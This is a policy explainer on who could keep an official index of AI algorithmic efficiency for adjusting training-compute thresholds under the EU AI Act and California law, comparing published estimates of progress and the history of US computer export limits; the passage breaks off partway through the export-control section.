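# Who could keep an official index of AI algorithmic progress

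## What would the index measure, and what would its keeper have to do?

An AI efficiency index would be a published number giving the factor by which the computing power needed to train a model of a fixed ability has fallen since a base date. The United States and the European Union have both used the amount of computing power spent on training to decide which AI models to regulate. But training methods keep improving, so next year a company can use less computing power to build a model as capable as one regulated this year. A government could respond by lowering the legal threshold in step with an official index. The body that computes the index would then help decide which companies the law covers.

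### Training compute, thresholds and progress

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Training feeds the model data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is different from a chip's speed, which is the number of operations the chip performs per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that performs 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would keep about half a million of those chips busy for a week at full speed.

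A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. In October 2023, US Executive Order 14110 set one at 10²⁶ operations. Companies training models above it had to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds as a first filter because training compute is easy to calculate, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. But Heim and Koessler would not use it to decide which safety measures a model needs, because it is only a crude proxy for danger.

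Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives a simple example. The model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as the older GPT-3 but scores substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Better training data accounts for part of such gains, and Epoch AI suspects it accounts for most of them, so the term "algorithmic" is slightly misleading.

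Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a fixed legal threshold has to come down once developers can train dangerous models with less compute than it specifies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would let regulators revise thresholds quickly, and notes that calling in an expert panel leaves open how the panel would choose the new number. An index is one way to choose it.

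### The rule and a worked example

The basic rule is a division:

new threshold = original threshold ÷ efficiency index

The index equals 1 on the base date. If progress runs at a steady factor of r per year, the index after t years is r^t.

Researchers have published rates of algorithmic progress of 3x, 6x and 60x a year. If the original threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, then after two years at 3x a year the index would be 9 and the threshold would fall to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 6x a year, the index would be 36 and the threshold 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 60x a year, the index would be 3,600 and the threshold 2.8 × 10²² FLOP.

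The rate of progress used can determine whether a model exceeds the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It is below the threshold if progress runs at 3x a year and above it at 6x. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller open model, took about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP. It is below the threshold at both of those rates, but at 60x it exceeds the threshold almost thirtyfold. Errors in the rate also compound. The gap between 3x and 60x is a factor of 20 after one year, 400 after two and 8,000 after three.

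The EU has no such rule in force. The AI Act allows updates to the threshold but, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, specifies no automatic formula.

### Where the three rates come from

Nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the usual way of estimating it to the way economists estimate productivity growth. They subtract the part of the rise in output that measured inputs explain, and call the rest productivity growth.

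The 3x figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. They began with a scaling law, a formula that relates a language model's prediction error to its number of parameters and amount of training data. They then treated each year's models as if they had more parameters and data than they really did, and measured progress by how fast that adjustment grew. The data covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, and the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports. That is about 2.7x a year, which people round to 3x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still relies on a 2024 study for its figure of 2 to 6x. Epoch AI has since recalculated the interval for Ho and Besiroglu's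 paper on updated data and now gives 1.5x to 64x, with the central estimate unchanged. These estimates cover pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text, and leave out the later stages that turn the result into a usable product.

The 6x figure dates from December 2025. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on a single capability scale by combining 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. They then assumed that capability C depends on training compute F as

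C = k · log F + b

where k is how much capability extra compute buys and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k they needed groups of models that differed in size but shared one training recipe. They had enough data for three such families, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year, and exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) comes to about 6.

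Across the three families, the estimate ranges from 1x to 50x. LLaMA alone gives 5x, LLaMA 2 gives 4x and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20x. The team could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 was so different and distrusted its result, but kept it because they had no strong reason to leave it out. A rate that might decide whom the law regulates is therefore based on twelve models from one company, and one doubtful result raises it.

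Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley reported the highest rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published on 24 December 2025. His method is the most direct of the three. For each capability level, he lists the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them and draws a line through them. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models. The weighted average of the slopes of each level's line is 57x a year, which he rounds to 60x, and the median is 16x. His overall estimate is lower, about 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

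| Estimate | Rate per year | 10²⁶ FLOP after two years |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, pre-training only | 3x (1.5 to 64x) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6x (1 to 50x) | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Ho and colleagues, models with the best algorithms | 9x (3 to 40x) | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Epoch AI, best guess, all training stages | 10x (2 to 50x) | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Scher, median of levels | 16x | 3.9 × 10²³ |
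| Scher, weighted average of levels | 60x | 2.8 × 10²² |

The lower estimates agree to some extent. A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, compares three of them: Epoch AI's halving time of about 8 months, a guess of about 4x a year from Dario Amodei of the developer Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3x by Gundlach and colleagues. The Gundlach estimate is based on the prices people pay to run models, so it is evidence about a related quantity. Epoch AI's newsletter gives only "several times per year", and its author, who co-wrote the 2024 and 2025 papers, says his best guess of 10x might change from day to day.

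### The keeper's choices drive the result

Much of this spread comes from people measuring different things under one name. An index keeper would have to choose among them.

The choice of capability level has the longest history, with some of the first measurements made in image recognition. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) varied the target accuracy on the same image collection and found that compute halved every 7.72 months for 60% accuracy, every 6.71 months for 80%, and every 0.67 months for 88%. That is about 3x a year for the easiest target and about 250,000x for the hardest. An old method might need almost unlimited compute to reach the newest accuracy, so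 the calculation credits nearly the whole gain to algorithms. These figures are for older image classifiers and should not be applied to language models, but the same effect still occurs.

It appears in Scher's data, for instance. The compute required for a score of 45 on his index fell at about 30,000x a year, while the compute required for 50, the next level up, fell at 2.1x a year. Grok 3 inflates the first figure. It was trained with a great deal of compute and was the first model past 45, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same mark with far less, though algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. When Scher recalculated the slope without Grok 3, it was still more than 3,000x a year, so that model explains only part of the figure. Scher gave the levels from 50 upward no weight in his average because at most two models set the trend at each. This is statistically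 sensible but awkward for a regulator, because a compute threshold is normally meant to catch models near the top.

The evidence suggests that algorithmic progress varies with the amount of compute used, so the level at which the index measures it matters. Epoch AI's newsletter describes an experiment in which the Transformer, the design behind current language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Ho and colleagues assume the same rate of progress at every scale because they lack the data to test anything else. The legal thresholds are 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, many orders of magnitude above the experiments.

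The keeper would also have to choose benchmarks. Artificial Analysis averages ten tests with equal weight, while Ho and colleagues fit a curve to 38. They acknowledge that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two makes it count double under their method. Developers can also train towards popular tests, and later models have had more opportunity to do so, which makes progress look faster than it is. The keeper would then have to choose the direction of comparison. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, a set of notes by Anson Ho, distinguishes the extra compute that 2020 algorithms would need to match those of 2024 from the compute that 2024 algorithms save in matching those of 2020. The two numbers can differ, but people often treat them as one.

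A good part of the argument over 3x and 60x comes from the difference between catch-up and frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the reduction in compute needed to repeat something a model has already done. Frontier progress is how much further the leading developers can go on a given amount of compute because their methods are better. Catch-up can run faster because followers learn from leaders, sometimes through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds both patterns in a single dataset. Improvements shared across the industry raised compute efficiency by a factor of 7.5 over the period, while the compute needed for modest capability levels fell by up to 8,000x. It also finds that developers differ by up to 61x in the compute they need for the same capability, so an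 industry-wide index would be wrong for almost every individual firm.

For a legal threshold, catch-up looks like the right quantity. Regulators need to know how little compute it now takes to build what once took 10²⁶ FLOP, and it makes no difference to the public whether the builder invented the method or copied it. That suggests a rate above 3x, but it doesn't establish 60x. A critic who commented on Scher's post argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, two models he considered wasteful, were driving the result. When Scher removed them, the rate fell from 57x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x, and the critic withdrew the strong form of his claim. Even so, removing the two models would raise the two-year threshold by about two thirds. The two had disagreed about "algorithmic progress", but their forecasts were close when they were asked for a specific quantity, the least compute that would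 match one particular model a year later. Scher said 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP and the critic said 3 × 10²³.

The keeper must also decide which operations count. When Heim and Koessler wrote, there was no standard way to measure training compute. They would count only pre-training, since fine-tuning, the later adjustment of a trained model, usually adds about 1% (14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of). The AI Act's recitals also include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Most of the published estimates leave those operations out for lack of data. If a keeper measured the fall in pre-training compute alone, a regulator who divided the AI Act's threshold by that figure would be adjusting a total by a rate measured on only part of it.

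Distillation makes this worse. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the compute, but only if the teacher's training is not counted. Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models. Scher includes them and points out that outsiders often cannot tell which models are distilled. Even counting the compute for a single model involves judgement. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a new language model, follows the EU's guidelines and multiplies the number of chips by running time, peak speed and utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Utilisation ranged from 0.85 in one stage to 0.35 in another, and the developer estimated the large model's values from runs of the small one. Erdil and Besiroglu, who studied older models as outsiders, often had to assume 0.3.

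The last item, failed experiments, is the hardest to observe. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) added up the compute behind 36 pre-training innovations and warned that his totals were a lower bound on what researchers had used, because published papers leave out failed runs. The estimates above count only the training of the finished model. That is probably correct for deciding whether a follower can repeat a known result, since followers do not need to repeat the failures. But a developer attempting something new also needs compute for failed experiments, so an index of finished runs would understate the total it needs.

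### Five jobs

Keeping the index involves five jobs, and different bodies could do them.

To collect the data, the keeper would need each model's training compute, release date and a measure of its capability. Compute is the hardest to get because many developers don't disclose it, and wrong estimates can distort the result. An early version of Scher's analysis gave rates as high as 200x because the compute estimates for a couple of small models were wrong. His method uses the model trained with the least compute at each capability level, so an underestimate can determine the trend.

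Computing the index means applying a method to the data. This is quick once somebody has chosen the method; Ho and colleagues' model takes a few seconds to fit. Choosing the method requires making the choices described above.

To certify a value, a named body declares that it follows the agreed method and that others may rely on it. The body is then responsible for the value, including any revision. Epoch AI collects data and computes estimates today, but a best guess in a newsletter is not a certified value, and its author presumably wouldn't want it used as one.

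Changing the threshold is a legal decision, and it can depend on factors that no efficiency index captures. For example, Heim and Koessler say regulators might raise a threshold because they learn that models just above it are harmless, or because cheaper training brings many small firms within its scope and makes oversight costly. Erben and colleagues, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶. Under an automatic trigger, a new index value changes the threshold with no further decision by anyone, so certifying that value carries the legal weight of changing the threshold.

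An enforcer has to find out whether a particular developer's model exceeds the threshold and act if the developer has ignored its duties. It wants the same compute figures that the index needs, and a developer that expects its answers to be used against it has reason to distort them.

The index keeper does the collecting, computing and certifying. By default, others should do the remaining two jobs, and a candidate that already does one of them would have to explain a conflict of interest.

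### Four tests for a keeper

A credible keeper has to be independent of the developers. That means no developer funds the index, lends it staff or can veto its method, and the people who run it hold no stake in the firms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the best current work, would not meet this standard, because Google DeepMind funded it and two of its five authors worked there. Such ties are ordinary in research, and nothing in the paper suggests a slanted result, but Google trains models that a threshold would cover.

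A keeper will struggle to have both independence and access to data, because the developers hold the data. A keeper passes if it can get compute figures for each stage, for both closed and open models, soon after training, and can check them against something other than the developer's word. Scher thinks OpenAI's o1 may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, but o1 is missing from his trend because he had no good estimate for it.

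A method is open if a competent stranger with the same data would get the same number. Ho and colleagues and Scher both do well on this because their code is public. But Scher says his weights for the different capability levels are subjective, and his estimate rises from 16x to 60x only when he uses them. An official keeper would have to publish such weights before seeing the data they apply to. It would also have to keep individual developers' figures secret, which neither project had to do.

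Resistance to political pressure is the hardest test to judge in advance. A keeper that passes would publish on a fixed date whatever the value, and nobody with an interest in the threshold could dismiss its head, cut its budget or delay a release because of a number. This test is harder to pass for this index than for a count of births because the estimates vary so widely. Someone who wanted a higher threshold could persuade the keeper, without falsifying anything, that LLaMA 3.1 is an unreliable family, which its own analysts already half believe. That would lower the rate from 6x to between 4x and 5x, and after two years the threshold would be at least about 50% higher than it otherwise would have been.

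## Who can change AI compute thresholds today?

The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold. Only the state legislature can change California's, and a state department advises it once a year. The legislature also considered bills that would have had a public body reset the threshold every year. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law on frontier AI (the most advanced models) uses a computed index or gives any body the job of measuring algorithmic progress.

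| Law or bill | Who studies the evidence | Who decides | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | The Commission, with expert advice | The Commission | When necessary |
| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Government Operations Agency | The same agency, if a board approves | Yearly from 2027 |
| California SB 53, draft of July 2025 | Attorney General | Attorney General | Yearly from 2027 |
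| California SB 53, in force | Department of Technology | State legislature | Yearly advice from 2027, no deadline for a decision |

### The European Union

Under Article 51 of the consolidated AI Act, the European Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Delegated acts are rules the Commission writes itself under a power in an existing law, though the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block them. Article 51 sets no timetable, so the Commission chooses when to act.

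The article lists algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as possible grounds for a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. Better hardware makes 10²⁵ operations cheaper without changing what they can achieve, so more developers cross the threshold. That is a reason to raise it if the regulator is short of staff. An efficiency index would give the Commission data only on the algorithms.

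The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Under *Recital 111*, part of the explanatory text before the Act's articles, the office should consult scientists, industry, civil society and other experts about adjusting the threshold. Developers can therefore comment on the threshold that determines whether the law covers them.

The most detailed advice so far came through the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. Between September 2024 and June 2025 the Centre ran a pool of 15 outside experts, working closely with the AI Office. The experts produced six studies, including *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025). The Joint Research Centre (2025) expected the findings to inform policy under the Act, but the opinions are the researchers' own and the Commission has not adopted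 them.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They think the lower figure catches too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. An office able to examine 20 models properly could probably handle the low end of that range but not the high end.

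For later changes they suggest that the enforcement authority review the threshold twice a year, looking at how many models it catches, how much recent models have improved and what evidence there is of better algorithms. They also compare three ways of organising updates:

- A formula could tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its size.
- The authority could hold reviews on fixed dates, with industry and technical experts.
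- A specialist body could assess the threshold continuously.

They lean towards continuous assessment because a permanent body would build expertise and could react quickly to a breakthrough. They warn that under any of the three approaches, developers could time their disclosures to influence the threshold.

Their list doesn't include an efficiency index. The formula comes closest, but it tracks the size of training runs, and Erben and colleagues say it may miss improvements in algorithms. They are also pessimistic about the data, since testing algorithms at the scale of the largest models is prohibitively expensive. They ask whether the enforcement authorities could pay for ablation studies, in which researchers remove one improvement at a time to measure its contribution. These studies would give a public body some measurements of its own, but if the Commission ran them itself, it would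 be producing the evidence for its own decision.

The other source of advice is a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the European Commission appointed on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms. According to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the panel's subjects include model classification and evaluation methods. In *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), the Commission sought expertise in compute measurements, among other fields.

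On paper, the panel is fairly independent. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an unofficial guide from artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that members must have no conflicts of interest with model providers, take instructions from nobody and publish a declaration of interests. The panel also publishes its opinions. But the tasks listed in the guide don't include measuring algorithmic progress, and the panel needs the AI Office's agreement to get information from a developer. Individual members are paid for specific tasks, which might suit reviewing an index better than routinely producing one.

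The threshold was still 10²⁵ FLOP in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. That text includes the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, so legislators had recently amended the law without changing the threshold. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months.

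A threshold that is too high does less damage in the EU than it might elsewhere, because the Commission can also designate a model below it as posing a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the panel. But the Commission has to know about each model first and designate them one at a time.

### California

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The 3 July 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have created a Frontier Model Division within the state's Government Operations Agency. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the division would have issued regulations updating the definition of a covered model, which started at 10²⁶ operations. It would also have reviewed developers' yearly compliance certificates, advised the Attorney General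 on violations and charged fees to cover its costs. As an index keeper, it would have had good contact with developers but depended on their fees and helped to enforce the law against them.

Under the bill that the California Legislature passed that August, the Government Operations Agency would have issued the yearly regulations itself, and a nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve them. The regulations would have updated two thresholds, one for an initial training run and a lower one, starting at 3 × 10²⁵, for fine-tuning an existing model. If the agency had missed its first deadline, the original thresholds would have stayed in force until it acted.

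The agency had to consider the compute used for models that seemed reasonably likely to cause critical harm, the thresholds in federal rules, and the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. So the bill's starting point was evidence of danger. The agency could have considered an estimate of algorithmic progress as a "technological development", but the bill did not require it to.

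The board's members could have no financial interest in a firm it regulated, but one seat was for a member of the AI industry. Whoever appointed a member could dismiss them at will. The governor appointed five of the nine members, so a governor who disliked a threshold could have dismissed a majority of the people who had to approve it, although the Senate would have had to confirm their replacements.

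Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". An index of algorithmic progress would be one part of such an analysis, though he didn't ask for one.

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, a narrower bill about transparency. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes a draft that let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation every year. But if the Attorney General concluded that developers with fewer resources, or well behind the frontier, could create substantial catastrophic risk, the only option was to send the legislature a proposal, because bringing those developers under the definition required a new law.

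That limit would have defeated much of the purpose of an efficiency index. The firms that catch up as algorithms improve are mostly behind the frontier, and lowering the threshold is one way to cover them.

By September the bill had replaced the Attorney General's power with an annual report to the legislature from the Department of Technology. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the power's removal among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the legislature must adopt any update itself.

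The California Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update three definitions: "frontier model" (still more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning), "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" (one with annual revenue above $500 million). It has to take into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, and it must align with a federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purposes;
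- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- whether developers can tell before they train or release a model that the law will cover them, the earlier the better;
- how complicated it is to work out whether the law covers a person or model, the simpler the better;
- whether outsiders can verify the answer without relying on the developer.

These are nearly the same criteria that the July draft gave the Attorney General. Algorithmic progress is not one of them, though it would fall under the department's general duty to assess recent evidence and developments.

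Two of the criteria would restrict how anyone could use an index. Training usually takes two to six months, according to Erben and colleagues, so a threshold that fell during a run could catch a developer that had planned to stay below it. Using the threshold in force when training began would avoid this. The other difficulty is verifying compute. Outsiders can roughly check a compute figure from chips and running time, but calculating it from the number of parameters and the amount of training data requires details that developers may treat as secret. The two methods can differ by a factor of two, so a model reported at 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP by one method might come out at 1.4 × 10²⁶ by the other, above a 10²⁶ threshold. A precise index wouldn't help much with a model that close to the threshold.

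The department also has little access to data. It collected comments through a public form, accepted them only before 1 June 2026, and told people not to include confidential or proprietary information. It may publish the responses with the senders' names, which is good for openness, but a developer that keeps its training compute secret would have no reason to reveal it there. The department's ordinary work is approving and overseeing the state's information technology projects, and SB 1047 had specified that the Board of Frontier Models be independent of it.

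The first report is due on 1 January 2027. In early August 2026, the state's register of required reports listed none as filed (California Agency Reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). The legislature doesn't have to respond to the reports the department files.

### New York and the federal government

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is the closest counterpart to SB 53. In autumn 2025, a Future of Privacy Forum comparison of the two described California's yearly recommendations on definitions and mentioned no equivalent in New York. That is weak evidence about the final act, because the governor had not yet signed the bill and could still negotiate substantial changes. New York has since finalised the act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's "New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models" (April 2026).

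At the federal level, section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions that triggered reporting and to update them regularly. Until the secretary defined them, the threshold was 10²⁶ operations. This power was broader than the one California's Department of Technology now has, because the secretary could change the number without a vote. It was also easier to abolish, and it ended when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

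### Should the threshold go up or down?

An index assumes the regulator wants to keep covering models of the same ability. Erben and colleagues ask whether that is the aim. A regulator might instead want to see the newest and most capable models first, to learn what is coming. The two aims require moving the threshold in opposite directions.

The wording of both laws fits the second aim fairly well. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve. California's department must recommend a definition of "frontier model" that applies to models at the frontier of development.

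Erben and colleagues would therefore expect regular increases. The training compute of leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, and a threshold would have to grow as fast to keep up with them. Starting from 10²⁵ FLOP, it would reach 1.6 × 10²⁶ to 2.5 × 10²⁶ after two years. A threshold that instead fell threefold a year to follow algorithmic progress would be at 1.1 × 10²⁴. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of 144 to 225, a larger gap than in most disagreements about the rate of progress itself.

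They also have a practical objection to lowering the number. Suppose a developer trained a model on 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023, when the methods were worse. If the EU threshold fell by 3x to 3.3 × 10²⁴, the law would presume that this old model posed a systemic risk, although it had not become any more capable. Erben and colleagues note that a lower threshold might need an added condition about when a model was developed. An index could provide that condition if each model faced the threshold for its own training date. The regulator would then have to keep a list of past thresholds and decide how to date a model that its developer keeps updating.

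They prefer raising the threshold partly because they assume training compute is growing faster than algorithms are improving, though they concede that the measurements are very uncertain. The assumption holds if algorithms improve 3x a year, but not if they improve 6x, or 10x, which is Epoch AI's later best guess. They accept that the threshold could need to be lowered if efficiency gains outpace the growth in compute.

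The disagreement is about whether an ability stays dangerous once it is no longer new. Erben and colleagues think society may adapt, for instance because other AI models help to defend against the harm, and they would deal with the spread of older abilities mainly through rules other than the threshold. Adaptation seems plausible for some kinds of misuse, but less plausible for help with a biological weapon, where the second group to get the ability may be more dangerous than the first. Someone with that worry would want the threshold to fall, and so would need an index.

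### Thresholds in dollars

Some of these laws also set a dollar threshold for coverage, which could cancel the effect of an index. Under SB 1047, a training run had to exceed the compute threshold and cost more than $100 million at market prices. Suppose that 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $100 million, as the pairing suggests. If the agency had cut the compute threshold to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years of 3x annual progress, a run of that size would have cost about $11 million. The law still wouldn't have covered it, because the cost condition would have kept the effective threshold near 10²⁶ FLOP.

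Cheaper computing would then have raised the effective compute threshold, because $100 million would have bought more operations each year. The version of New York's act that the Future of Privacy Forum described would have had the same problem, because it applied to developers that spent at least $100 million on compute. Lowering the compute threshold would have more effect under SB 53, because frontier developers with revenue below $500 million still have to publish a report on each new model, though the heavier duties apply only above that revenue.

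SB 1047 would have automatically adjusted only its dollar amounts, raising them each year from 2026 with the California Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers. The bill specified the publisher (the state's Department of Industrial Relations), the twelve months to use and rounding to the nearest $100. It left the compute thresholds in the same definition to yearly regulations. A legislature that wanted to index those too would have had no official series to use.

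## What happened when governments kept revising computer export limits?

AI compute thresholds are too new to have much history, but the United States has been revising a similar limit since the early 1990s. To keep powerful computers out of foreign weapons programmes, it requires a licence to export computers above a set performance to certain countries. The President raised that limit seven times between 1993 and January 2002, nearly a thousandfold in all, according to *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office). GAO audits the government for Congress and reviewed several of the increases, so there is a good record of how officials chose each number.

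### MTOPS and the country tiers

The limit used a measure called Composite Theoretical Performance, expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). It measures a computer's speed, whereas training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. "Theoretical" means that the rating was calculated from the machine's design, not measured by running a program. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), chip makers had to rate every processor they made, and computer companies had to rate every system they sold.

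From January 1996 the limit also depended on the destination. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) describes four tiers of countries:

- Tier 1 (Western Europe, Japan and other close allies) needed no licences.
- Tier 2 (106 countries, including South Korea and most of Latin America) needed them above 10,000 MTOPS.
- Tier 3 (50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel) needed them above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones.
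- Tier 4 (seven countries, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea) could buy almost nothing.

Most of the argument was about tier 3. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration raised that tier's limit in *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), in rules of March and October 2000 both titled *Revisions to License Exception CTP*, and in *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001). The last increase appeared in the Federal Register in 2002.

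| Start date | Tier 3 limit, civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Multiple of previous limit | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | | Machines of this speed would be widely available by 1997 |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 | Rapid evolution of computer technology |
| March 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 | Continuing technological advancement |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 | A 26,000 MTOPS machine expected in early 2001 |
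| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 | Rapid advances in computing capability |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 | 32-processor machines expected in early 2002 |

The President announced the limit of 28,000 in August 2000 with immediate effect, and the bureau published the rule in October. That rule also removed the distinction between civilian and military buyers.

The limit rose 27-fold in just over six years, or about 1.7x a year. Growth was 1.2x a year until August 1999 and 2.9x a year after that. By the usual rule of thumb, processor performance doubles every 18 months, or about 1.6x a year, so the limit roughly kept pace with processors over the whole period.

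In 1998 GAO put a personal computer with a 350 MHz Pentium II chip at 408 MTOPS. By August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor had an official rating of between 3,000 and 4,000. That is growth of about 3x a year, which is an overestimate because it compares an ordinary chip with the fastest one. The tier 3 limit rose about 2x a year over the same period.

In the last phase, the limit rose faster than chip speeds. The August 2000 limit was based on a 26,000 MTOPS machine with eight processors, or about 3,250 MTOPS each if the rating is divided evenly. The 190,000 MTOPS limit was based on a machine with 32 processors at about 5,900 each. The processors were 1.8 times as fast, but there were four times as many, so most of the increase came from choosing a bigger machine as the reference. An efficiency index has the same weakness, since its keeper can change the result by changing the capability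 level the index tracks.

### A lower and an upper bound

The 1996 limits used a method from *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford University study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart that the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned. The study looked for a workable range for the limit. The lower bound was the performance below which the government could no longer control exports. The upper bound was the performance that important national security applications needed, so a limit above it would allow exports of computers that could run them. If the lower bound ever rose above the upper bound, no limit would be worth having.

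The study put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in 1995 and projected that it would reach 7,000 by 1997. It found many US security applications running at about 7,000 MTOPS and at 10,000 or more. The government then set its civilian limit for tier 3 at 7,000 and its limit for tier 2 at 10,000.

Goodman and his colleagues judged how controllable a computer was by what it would cost to control. This depended on the machine's power, size and price, how easily a buyer could upgrade it, how many units the maker sold, and whether it sold them directly or through resellers. They argued that a model became uncontrollable after about two years on the market, because owners replaced their machines and the original seller lost track of the old ones.

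GAO thought the evidence for this was weak. The study did not estimate what control would cost, and it put the number of units at which computers become hard to track anywhere from 200 to several thousand. It also did not assess what countries such as China could do with the computers, although that was part of its assignment. Its principal author replied that the government did not collect the data. Officials also could not explain why the limit for military buyers was 2,000 MTOPS when the study had called everything below 4,000 uncontrollable.

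The follow-up, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), re-examined whether the case for controls still held and in what range a limit could lie. It was part of the Commerce Department's periodic review of the controls, which President Clinton had ordered in 1993. His order therefore gave the government something close to a regular measurement by academics of where a limit could sensibly be. But two government departments paid for the study, and the academics depended on them for intelligence about foreign users, which they mostly did not get.

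An efficiency index would not show how much AI capability is dangerous. Export officials tried for ten years to measure how much computing power was dangerous and never did it properly.

### Congress asks for reasons

After the 1996 change, approved export licences for high-performance computers fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. The number exported rose from 301 to 3,330, though GAO cautioned that the new rules might not explain all of the change. Exporters shipped 77 of the computers to China without individual licences, and 17 reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally.

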